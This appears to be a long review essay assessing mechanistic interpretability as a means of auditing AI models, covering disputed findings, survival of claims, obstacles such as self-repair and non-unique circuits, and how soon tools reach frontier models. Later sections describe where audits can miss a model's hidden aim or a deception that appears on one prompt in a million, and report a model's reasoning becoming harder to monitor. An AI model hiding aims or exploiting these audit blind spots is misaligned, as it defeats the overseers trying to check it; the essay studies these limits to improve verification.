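In January 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained how a small network does clock arithmetic, in which 10 + 3 = 1. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles, like moving a clock's hand forward three hours. Five months later *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported networks that had learned the same task differently. These networks average the positions of the two numbers and identify which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in.

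The two methods should leave different traces. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 4 and 1 + 7 both equal 8, and adding angles is equally easy in both cases. But 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, where all the slices meet. A network that uses midpoints should therefore be less confident when the numbers are far apart. The scores that the two methods give to a possible answer c are

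clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, here 30 degrees. The extra factor is 1 for 4 and 4, and 0 for 1 and 7.

Zhong and colleagues found this extra factor in a network with a simplified form of attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. When they isolated one of the network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its outputs, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. The network makes up for the weak spots by using several circles at once. It was right 32.8 per cent of the time with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The clock account still fitted a network with ordinary attention.

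At that point the claim had only been narrowed, and it was unclear whether every new design would need its own explanation. Then *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) examined a step of the pizza method that Zhong and colleagues had checked only by listing the outputs for every input. In May 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks and pizzas are two ways of carrying out one more general algorithm. It resembles a puzzle in which you identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The network similarly combines several rough clues, one from each circle, to find the single answer that fits them all.

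A very general account can be uninformative because it may fit anything. This one made the testable prediction that the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed it for clocks, pizzas and a simpler type of network. The rough clues are also a looser version of the checks that Stander and colleagues found in networks trained on reorderings, so the account connects two disputes that had seemed separate.

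### A truth detector that found "banana"

The third dispute ended less happily. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published contrast-consistent search, a method for finding what a model takes to be true without giving it any correct answers. They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and trained a probe to give each a probability of being true. If p and q are the two probabilities, training minimised

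(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)²

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second penalizes pairs in which both are near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.04 has a loss of 0.0001 + 0.0016, or 0.0017. Averaged over ten sets of questions, the method was somewhat more accurate than asking the models directly.

Truth fits this pattern, as does any other feature that divides the questions into two groups. Suppose some questions contain the word "banana". A probe would have a loss of exactly zero if it gave the "yes" statement a 1 when the word is present and a 0 when it is absent, and did the reverse for the "no" statement. In June 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann reported that these probes failed to generalise in basic ways. In December Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any feature that splits the questions in two can achieve this minimum loss.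 When they added "banana" to some prompts and "shed" to others, the method tended to find the added word instead of the answer.

The original accuracy figures held up, as did the broader evidence that activations carry information about truth, which probes trained on correct answers can read. The central claim failed because the method was meant for people who don't have the correct answers, and they can't tell whether the probe has found truth or just the most prominent difference between the prompts.

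### Natural language autoencoders after five months

Anthropic announced natural language autoencoders on 7 May 2026 under the title "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The claims in the technical paper were more cautious. The first critique to test the descriptions appeared in July, and by late October several groups had published objections, replies and fixes.

The experiment with concealed words is a good reply to the objection that verbalisers only paraphrase the text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* compares copies of the same model, each hiding a different word. The descriptions named a copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. All the copies were given the same text, so the text can't explain the difference.

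Another objection is that the verbaliser, itself a language model, may report its own knowledge. If an activation holds only the idea of an awards ceremony, the verbaliser can easily add a plausible host and date. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a text about the Directors Guild of America Awards. The concealed words help with this objection too, because the verbalisers were made for the original models and never trained on the copies, so they could not have drawn a copy's concealed word from their own knowledge.

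Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of each copy and had the verbaliser describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most copies, and training on such differences improved results on held-out copies. Still, a single word that a model has learned to hint at is probably among the easiest hidden things to find.

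Zhao and colleagues propose a repair that separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model turns the activation back into text, which a person can inspect, and a second answers questions using only that text. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the best competing method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details, but the comparison did not include natural language autoencoders. The extra training also made the text more repetitive. In one configuration, the share of outputs made up largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5 to 36.6 per cent. More importantly, the repair trains the first model to recover the source text, and the other objection to verbalisers is that they do exactly this. The repair makes the tool more accurate about what a model has read, but does not show whether the tool can reveal anything else.

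### Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

The most serious objection is that a description can identify an activation and still be false, just as "the woman in the red coat" can pick out the right person in a room even if her coat is orange. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* develops this objection at length.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a released verbaliser for a 7-billion-parameter model. He changed each of 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 per cent of the changes made a detectable difference. Rewording the descriptions did little harm, while masking their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend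 mostly on the general topic.

Some of the other 98 per cent of the claims may be true, because a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction. The test also misses a lot. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, correcting for this would raise the 2 per cent figure to only about 7 per cent.

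A second experiment, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor to judge which of two descriptions matched an activation. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons where the wrong description came from a different conversation. When the wrong description was the right one with one claim made false, it chose the true version 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that isn't clearly better than guessing. A human auditor would probably do worse, because the reconstructor could compare each description with the actual activation.

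The two experiments got different results on private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor has learned to interpret correctly. Dingeto found them in all five ordinary training runs on artificial data. When he switched to a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording lost most of its effect. The other experiment found no codes in the one released verbaliser it tested, and rewriting the descriptions with an uninvolved model hardly hurt the reconstruction. Private codes may therefore be a risk of the method but uncommon in current tools.

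The best reply to the objection is an experiment that doesn't rely on the reconstruction score. When a Claude model was about to write the second line of a couplet, the verbaliser's description included a plan to end the line on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt activations from the original and edited versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. This is good evidence that the description captured something that affected the output, but weaker evidence for claims about beliefs. For example, the published checks on test awareness would give much the same results for a belief that the prompt was a test as for a state that only registered how artificial the prompt looked.

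Researchers have proposed two repairs for the training goal:

- Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, ask the reconstructor for the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of one best guess. For example, suppose one description fits the values −1 and 1 equally well, while another fits 0 three times in four and otherwise −2 or 2. The best single guess is 0 for both, with the same average squared error of 1, but the two ranges are plainly different. On three families of models, this kept the gains from ordinary training and slowed the growth of false claims. (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found no such growth, so the problem may depend on the model or on how researchers count.)
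- Dingeto changes the target model. He adds small classifiers to its training so that chosen content stays readable. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, a new verbaliser then stated the chosen content correctly about 45 per cent of the time, against almost never without the change. A separate probe could also catch false claims about that content, even after an adversary had rewritten them to get a good reconstruction score. But the developer has to choose the content in advance, so this helps to confirm a suspected problem more than to find an unknown one.

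The outcome depends heavily on which version of the claim an assessor records. The critiques barely challenge the abstract's claim that the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and "grow more informative over training", but they seriously weaken the idea that the method turns thoughts into text. A fair summary is that verbalisers are good at identifying the general topic of an activation and can sometimes reveal content absent from the text, but their specific claims need checking. "Narrowed" seems the right outcome to record for now, though most of the critiques test a single released model and so need testing too.

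### Eight more claims

In February 2022, Meng and colleagues located facts in the middle layers of a model by tracing which activations mattered, and edited them there. In January 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results were almost unrelated to which layer was best to edit. This removed the reason for using tracing to choose a layer, although the editing method still worked.

Olsson and colleagues argued in March 2022 that induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, might account for most of its ability to learn from examples in a prompt. In February 2025 Yin and Steinhardt showed that another kind of head matters more for many such tasks, and that many heads of this other kind start out as induction heads during training. In November 2022 Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads that completes sentences like "When Mary and John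 went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in July 2024 that the circuit's faithfulness score depends substantially on how researchers disable the rest of the model.

Three later claims concern tools that auditors use. Anthropic claimed in October 2023 that sparse autoencoder features stand for single concepts, but research on feature absorption challenged this in September 2024. Panickssery and colleagues reported in December 2023 that steering vectors changed a range of behaviours in Llama 2, but Tan and colleagues showed in July 2024 that the effect varies widely between inputs and is sometimes the opposite of what was intended. Arditi and colleagues reported in June 2024 that a single direction controls refusal, but Wollschläger and colleagues found several independent directions in February 2025.

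Two claims seem to have met no serious challenge. Engels and colleagues found that models represent the days of the week in a circle and use that circle to calculate. Anthropic found that Claude plans rhymes in advance, which the "rabbit" experiment supports.

| Claim | Public | Challenged | Months | Outcome | Does the newer account explain more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shows where to edit a fact | Feb 2022 | Jan 2023 | 11 | Narrowed | No |
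| Induction heads drive learning from a prompt | Mar 2022 | Feb 2025 | 35 | Narrowed | Yes |
| 26 heads complete the "Mary and John" sentences | Nov 2022 | July 2024 | 20 | Narrowed | No |
| Contrast-consistent search finds truth | Dec 2022 | June 2023 | 6 | Overturned | Yes |
| Networks do clock arithmetic by adding angles | Jan 2023 | June 2023 | 5 | Reconciled | Yes |
| Networks combine reorderings by multiplying matrices | Feb 2023 | Dec 2023 | 10 | Reconciled | Yes |
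| Autoencoder features stand for single concepts | Oct 2023 | Sept 2024 | 11 | Narrowed | Yes |
| Steering vectors work across many behaviours | Dec 2023 | July 2024 | 7 | Narrowed | In part |
| Days of the week form a circle | May 2024 | None known | 29 so far | Standing | – |
| One direction controls refusal | June 2024 | Feb 2025 | 8 | Narrowed | Yes |
| Claude plans rhymes in advance | Mar 2025 | None known | 19 so far | Standing | – |
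| Verbalisers describe what an activation holds | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 | Narrowed | Too early |

These twelve claims are a demonstration, not a proper sample, because nobody chose them by a rule that ignored whether they held up. Several are famous partly because somebody challenged them, so their failure rate is probably higher than that of headline results in general.

### Estimating how long claims survive

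It would be a mistake to divide the two standing claims by twelve and conclude that 17 per cent of claims survive. Some claims are four years old and others only a few months. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients join a trial late, and they solve it with the Kaplan–Meier estimate:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which a claim fails

Here S(t) is the estimated share of claims that last longer than t months, n is the number of claims still unchallenged and under observation just before a failure, and d is the number that fail at that time. A claim that has not failed counts in n up to its present age and then drops out. For this calculation, a claim fails at the time of the challenge that narrowed it, overturned it or led to its reconciliation with a rival.

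| Months | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 35 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The claim about rhymes leaves the calculation at 19 months, so n is 3, not 4, at 20 months. Half the claims had failed by ten months. With so few claims, the margin of error on that figure is about 28 percentage points either way, and the final fall to zero depends on one claim.

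The definition of failure matters even more. If only overturned claims count, the single failure is at six months, when 11 claims were old enough to be under observation, so S(t) stays at 10/11, or 91 per cent, from then on. The estimate at three years is therefore 0 or 91 per cent, depending on the definition. The 0 per cent figure is more useful to someone who wants to rely on a claim exactly as published, and the 91 per cent figure to someone who wants to know whether the claim was at least partly right.

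Very recent claims should hardly affect the result. Suppose an assessor adds one from July 2026, such as the work Gurnee and colleagues published that month. By October it has been exposed to criticism for three months, so it counts in n only at two months, and every later value of S(t) rises by less than 1 per cent in relative terms. The simple share of standing claims, however, would rise from 2 in 12 (17 per cent) to 3 in 13 (23 per cent) because of a claim that few people have had time to test.

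If a proper sample gave similar figures, an assessor would have good reason to wait about a year before letting a new result change the verdict on the field.

### Self-correction or no accumulation

Fast reversals can be a good sign, since a field in which nobody checked results would have a perfect survival curve. Interpretability researchers have recreated each other's experiments, often within a year, and some of the tests have become stricter. Between February 2023 and October 2024, the standard of evidence for the reordering networks rose from a plausible account to a proof, which failed for many of the networks.

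The case against the field is that researchers keep accepting tests that a false explanation can also pass. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that replacing a network's trained weights with random ones hardly changed some saliency maps. Contrast-consistent search had a loss that "banana" could satisfy. The alterations to the reordering networks gave similar results when the explanation was wrong, and verbalisers can get a good reconstruction score with false details. If researchers were learning from each reversal, this mistake should become rarer.

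A reasonable way to decide between these readings is to check whether the newer account explains both what the old claim got right and something the old claim could not explain. This is close to Lakatos's test, applied to one claim at a time. For six of the ten challenged claims in the table, the newer account does both. That favours self-correction, but the two clearest cases involve small networks trained on arithmetic, where researchers can check every possible input. For commercial models, newer accounts more often set limits on a claim than replace it with a better one.

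Better explanations are also not quite enough for verification. Farquhar and colleagues added to knowledge by explaining why contrast-consistent search had worked and when it would fail, but auditors lost a tool. An assessor should therefore also record what auditors can do after a correction that nobody could do before the original claim. Verbalisers, for example, already let auditors name a concealed word. If several years of corrections added few such abilities, the field could be healthy as a science and still be making no progress towards verification.

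### Scrutiny, silence and replication

The four claims from 2022 lasted a median of 15.5 months and the four from 2023 lasted 8.5. The number of critics has probably grown, which could shorten these times even if the work is no worse. If 20 groups each have a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in any month, the first will find it after about five and a half months on average. With 40 groups, it takes about three. Openness also speeds up criticism. Verbalisers drew criticism quickly partly because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions for four open models. A comparison over time should therefore account for how many people tried to test each claim.

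Unpublished failures bias the count downward. A student who can't reproduce a result may assume that the mistake is hers and move on, which makes the claim look more durable than it is. Successful replications are also hard to publish, so a claim with no published refutation may have passed many tests or never been tested.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, start from the dispute over reorderings, in which two peer-reviewed papers disagreed until a third reconciled them. They point out that replications, negative results and small criticisms already exist, but are easily lost because they are scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. They propose a shared platform where people could add such results to a published paper at any time. Guidelines for good experiments would be based on what worked there, and another system would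 track which claims depend on which evidence. If someone discovered that a certain kind of alteration gives similar results even when the explanation is false, this system would flag every other claim that relies on that kind of alteration.

The proposed platform would be useful only if busy researchers contributed, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and stay open to revision. Some replication work is already under way. Second Look Research, for instance, aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research.

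The most useful addition for an assessor would be a register in which researchers announce attempts to replicate a claim before they know the result. Failed replications would then be visible even if nobody wrote them up. The register would also show whether anyone had tried to refute the two standing claims in the table.

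## Checking whether known obstacles shrink as models grow

One unsolved problem can hold back a field that is making progress on all its others. Suppose a tool exposes a hidden aim only if the aim shows up in the tool's simplified copy of the model, somebody can read the features involved, and at least one test input activates the aim. If the chances are 90, 90 and 30 per cent and don't depend on one another, the tool exposes about 24 per cent of hidden aims. Raising the first two chances to 99 per cent would look like excellent progress, but the total would reach only 29 per cent. Doubling the third chance instead would raise the total to 49 per cent.

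An assessor should track each obstacle separately and ask what would remove it. Money and engineering would be enough to remove some, others require a new idea, and a few may be limits that no method can overcome.

| Obstacle | First reported | Late 2026 | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error left by sparse dictionaries | 2023 | Lower, but nowhere near zero | Open question |
| Features spread across layers | 2021 | New tools cover part of each layer | Mostly cost, with attention still an open question |
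| Self-repair after interventions | 2022 | Weaker in larger models on one task, and easier to predict | Open question, shrinking |
| Several explanations for one behaviour | 2025 | Also present in real language models | Limit in principle unless researchers add assumptions |
| Failure on unfamiliar inputs | 2023 | Little change | Open question |
| Computing cost | 2024 | Affordable for developers | Engineering cost |
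| Long agentic tasks | 2025 | Growing with the tasks | Engineering cost and an open question |

### Errors, layers and cost

Replacing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them still makes the model noticeably worse, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. Sharkey and colleagues cite a similar test on GPT-2 small, a much weaker model. Its performance fell by 10 per cent when the autoencoders were trained on text from the task, and by 40 per cent when they were trained on general text.

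Researchers who trace circuits often add an "error node" to hold everything the features missed. The features and the error node then add up to the full activation, but the error node can't be interpreted. Engels and colleagues could predict much of the error from the activation with a linear formula, so it isn't random noise. This is mildly encouraging, because a better method might capture the error's structure. It also means that dictionaries may leave out the same kinds of content every time.

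An autoencoder that reads one layer can also miss features that several layers build up together. The cross-layer transcoder of 2025 reads features at each layer and lets each feature contribute to the output of every later one. Barez and colleagues give the number of weights this takes as

N = (e × d² / 2) × (L² + 3L)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of an activation and e is the size of each layer's dictionary relative to d. A model with 32 layers and activations 4,096 numbers long has roughly 7 billion weights. With e = 32, its transcoders would have about 300 billion. Making the model twice as deep would double its own size but nearly quadruple theirs.

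Training a full set of transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, took only about 3,844 hours of processor time, or less than $10,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. A set for a frontier model would cost far more, but at these prices the expense restricts academics more than the companies that build such models. Even with enough money, researchers do not yet have an account of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Transcoders replace only the feed-forward part, which processes tokens one at a time, and leave attention unchanged.

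### Self-repair

Disabling part of a model can understate that part's importance, because other parts can compensate. In 2022 Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that supply the name in the "Mary and John" sentences and found that other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers when a model recalls facts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it across model families and sizes on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. An auditor who disables a suspicious part and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model wasn't using it.

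This is the one obstacle with direct evidence that it shrinks as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, 2026) used the "Mary and John" task on six models of the Pythia family, which share the same training data. They disabled the heads that retrieve the right name until those heads' direct contribution to its lead over the wrong name fell by 0.5 logits (a logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible next token). In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network added back about 0.55 logits, so the damaged model did slightly better than the intact one. In the largest, with 12 billion, it added back only about 0.12, so the right name's lead in the output fell by 0.38 logits.

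Much of the difference comes from attention heads that reduce the right name's lead. In the smallest model, these heads normally cancel about a quarter of that lead, and they cancel less when the signal they respond to weakens. In the largest model, they cancel only about 5 per cent, so weakening the signal can restore little of the lead. Gupta and colleagues saw the same trend in a second family of models, but 12 billion weights is small by current standards, and one sentence-completion task provides little evidence about deception.

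Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing really switches on when researchers disable a part. In their account, a later part's contribution to the answer is

E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the signal from the earlier part, 1 in the intact model and 0 when researchers remove it. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. The later part contributes −1.5 in the intact model and 0.5 after the removal. It appears to have come to the rescue, although it has followed the same rule throughout. On a true-or-false task in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, 68 of the 81 parts tested had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths the researchers had held back, typically to within 9 per cent of each part's range.

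If this holds more widely, auditors could calculate the repair and subtract it. The lines describe averages over many prompts, though, so they don't account for the variation between prompts that Rushing and Nanda found. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) offers a more practical remedy, disabling the main circuit first and then looking for parts that have become important. But the repair researchers have been studying may be a small part of a much more general process. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports layers correcting one another several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs, with nothing disabled.

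### More than one explanation

A network that computes "exclusive or" outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Both methods give the same outputs, so you can only tell which one the network uses by looking inside it.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network for this task with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. Most of these were incompatible with one another. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000.

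Training a toy network on several tasks at once reduced the number of rival explanations, up to about four tasks. A language model performs a huge number of tasks with the same weights, so it may allow far fewer rival explanations than the toy networks did. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ, but they want someone to show why the problem would disappear.

The theoretical result is harder to avoid. On one widely used definition, an algorithm explains a network if changing a step of the algorithm always has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations. Matching steps to activations requires a translation between them, and most researchers allow only linear translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network can match any algorithm.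 They also perfectly matched an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task, so the match came from the translation.

Allowing only linear translations avoids this but misses whatever a model stores in some other way. Sutter and colleagues also found that a simpler translation is enough for a perfect match as training goes on, so simplicity is probably informative. But nobody has a principled rule for how complicated a translation may be. This makes non-uniqueness a limit in principle unless we assume something about how models store information. If we do, whether it is a limit remains an open question.

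Real language models show a milder form of the problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Overwriting 12 chosen neurons usually made the model give the intermediate step as its answer, while overwriting 12 random ones never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one model, overwriting four neurons was enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was less confident in its answer.

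*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examines whether two competent analysts would file the same account of a model under the European Union's AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. Mahale ran circuit discovery on GPT-2 small with thousands of combinations of published settings and used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short standard statement. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement (41 per cent) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common (28 per cent) placed it in the late layers. Comparing only circuits of equal size, and ignoring size in the statement, reduced the disagreement to 27 per cent. Random circuits disagreed more than that, so circuit discovery does find something. The study covers one old model and one task.

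Studying circuits at a different level of detail doesn't obviously help. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components look much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons are too fine to characterise a task in general. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit can score well on faithfulness while combining several distinct mechanisms.

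None of this matters much to someone who only wants to confirm a suspected problem, since an explanation that lets them predict and change the behaviour is good enough. It matters more to someone who wants to remove a harmful mechanism, because a second group of neurons could perform the same function. It matters most for certifying a model, where two explanations may fit every test but predict different behaviour on an untested input.

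### Unfamiliar inputs and long tasks

The features in an autoencoder's dictionary depend on the text researchers used to train it. Sharkey and colleagues describe autoencoders that had no good feature for refusing harmful requests when trained on general text, but did when trained on chats. Someone looking for a model's unknown aim can't know which training text would produce a feature for it.

There is little sign of progress on this. Barez and colleagues report that cross-layer transcoders have mostly been tested on short passages like those in their training data, and that nobody has adequately tested them on unusual or adversarial inputs. The transcoders also copy the model more accurately on factual recall and grammar than on complex reasoning, and planning to deceive someone would presumably involve reasoning.

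Long tasks were hardly an issue when researchers developed most of these tools. Google DeepMind's team listed long tasks among its obstacles in December 2025 because models now work through many steps, with tool use and random sampling along the way, which makes the procedure under study much more complicated. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or the choice of a particular word.

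One partial answer is to average the activations over a whole conversation turn and train an autoencoder on the averages. If 100 features are active on each token, a 500-token turn gives 50,000 activations to read with single-token features, but only 100 with averaged features. In one example, a model answered a number puzzle wrongly. The leading single-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the leading averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model chose the averaged features as the better description of the turn 77 per cent of the time. However, it picked the right turn out of ten 74 per cent of the time with averaged features, against 95 per cent with single-token features.

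Averaging makes brief activity hard to detect. If a feature has a strength of 20 on five tokens of a 1,000-token turn and is otherwise inactive, its average strength is 0.1.

### Why absence is hardest to certify

Circuit tracers study the original model indirectly, through a replacement model in which transcoders substitute for every feed-forward layer. The replacement model has two versions.

A full replacement model is a copy of a language model in which every feed-forward output comes from readable features. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic tested one for an 18-layer model in 2025, and its top prediction matched the original's on only about half of prompts. If an auditor found no deceptive mechanism in that copy, the finding might not hold for the original, because the two often behave differently.

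The local version matches the original exactly, but only on one prompt at a time. Researchers run the original on the prompt and record where its attention went and how it rescaled its activations. They fix the copy to those values, then add a correction at each layer for whatever the transcoder got wrong. These steps guarantee the match, and they also create places where a mechanism could escape notice:

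- The corrections are lists of numbers that nobody can read. A mechanism that the transcoder failed to learn would be in them.
- The copy takes the original's attention as given. Suppose a head looks for signs that the model is in real use and passes them on. The graph might show the information arriving, but it would not explain why the head looked for it.
- A graph covers one prompt. If the mechanism is inactive on that prompt, it won't appear.
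- Later layers may hide the importance of a part, and a different circuit may explain the same output equally well.

A positive finding is much easier to check than a negative one, which gives researchers no specific direction to test in the original model. If the copy contains a feature that seems to drive deception, they can change the corresponding direction in the original and see whether its behaviour changes.

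Better agreement between the copy and the original doesn't solve this. Suppose a model deceives its users on one prompt in a million. A copy that lacked the mechanism behind this deception, but was otherwise perfect, would agree with the original on 99.9999 per cent of prompts and still miss the only thing researchers were looking for.

A limit on how far the original can depart from the copy, whatever the input, would help. Wu and colleagues found such a limit for about half of their reordering networks, which had only 14,400 possible inputs. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts if each token has 50,000 options. Certification may still be possible, because some proofs don't have to check inputs one by one, but nobody has a useful limit for a large language model. An auditor would also need a definition of "deceptive mechanism" precise enough to prove that no part of the network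 fits it.

### Models trained to be easier to read

If the simplified copy is the problem, researchers can try to train a model that doesn't need one. An early attempt at Anthropic in 2022 used an activation function that multiplies each neuron's value by its share in a softmax across the layer, which exaggerates differences. For example, values of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05. One neuron then dominates, and more neurons each come to represent a single concept. But many concepts were still represented in the small values, and a later step that rescales activations made those values large enough for the model to use.

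OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are a more thorough version of the idea. After each training step, Leo Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. The sparsest models ended up with fewer than 1 per cent of their weights. Each neuron then received input from only a few others, which made the circuit for a simple task small enough to follow by hand. The researchers tested the circuits by replacing activations with their averages, and found them necessary and sufficient for their tasks.

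Sparse models are attractive for verification because auditors would read the same network that users get, with no approximation error. But a sparser model of a given size performs worse. Larger sparse models had smaller circuits at the same performance, though OpenAI's researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary ones of similar ability. Barez and colleagues report that keeping such models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remains hard. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights in 2020, about 3,500 times as many as a sparse model with 50 million. If the workable size doubled every year, it would take nearly 12 years to reach GPT-3's size.

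A cheaper compromise is to retrain an existing model around an autoencoder, so that its activations are sums of a few dictionary entries. Recent work also forces the entries to be at right angles to one another, which gives each activation only one possible description. This partly solves two obstacles. However, retraining produces a different model, so a clean result would apply to the model people use only if the developer released the retrained version. In late 2025, the Google DeepMind team saw no sign that models of this general kind would become affordable at the frontier.

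### Measuring the lag

Besides the obstacles that still limit the tools, an assessor needs to know how long auditors wait for the tools that do work. This lag is the time from a method's first demonstration to its use on a frontier model, one of the most capable models of the day. It helps to record separately when researchers first ran the method on a commercial model and when a developer used it to check a frontier model's behaviour.

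| Method | First public demonstration | First run on a commercial model | Use in checking a frontier model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders on language models | October 2023 | May 2024, Claude 3 Sonnet | September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 months |
| Attribution graphs | March 2025 | March 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku | By June 2026 | At most about 15 months |
| Natural language autoencoders | May 2026 | By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Below zero |

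Attribution graphs are the diagrams that circuit tracing produces. Their date is the least certain because Anthropic did not name a model when it mentioned them in June 2026 as one of the things it does with features from worrying transcripts. The last row is negative because Anthropic used verbalisers to audit Opus 4.6 at least three months before it published the method. An assessor who could count from the first internal demonstration instead would get a small positive number.

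The lag has clearly shrunk, though all three rows come from a single company that invents the tools and owns the models. Independent researchers can't run any of these tools on a closed model, so their wait is indefinite. A very short lag also leaves little time for outside testing. The first published critique of verbalisers' output came five months after the release of Opus 4.6, so Anthropic was using the tool before anyone outside had tested it.

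### Comparing the lag with growth in capability

What a lag costs depends on how much models change during it. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. The leading model when sparse autoencoders appeared was GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes in METR's figures. By August 2025, just before the audit of Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 had reached 214 minutes, about 60 times as long. The horizon was about an hour when attribution graphs appeared, and at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026. (A correction by METR in March 2026 lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.)

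For natural language autoencoders, there was hardly any growth to miss. But a tool that arrives on time can still cover a smaller share of what models do each year. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that one version of METR's time horizon was doubling every four months or slightly longer. If transcripts lengthen in proportion, which is only a guess, the amount auditors have to read will grow about eightfold each year. Averaging over turns of 500 tokens cuts the reading by a factor of 500, but transcripts would grow that much in about nine doublings, or roughly three years.

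Models may also be getting harder to check by means other than interpretability. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Reading a model's written reasoning is among the easiest and most useful black-box methods, so researchers now need interpretability to find more of what this method misses.

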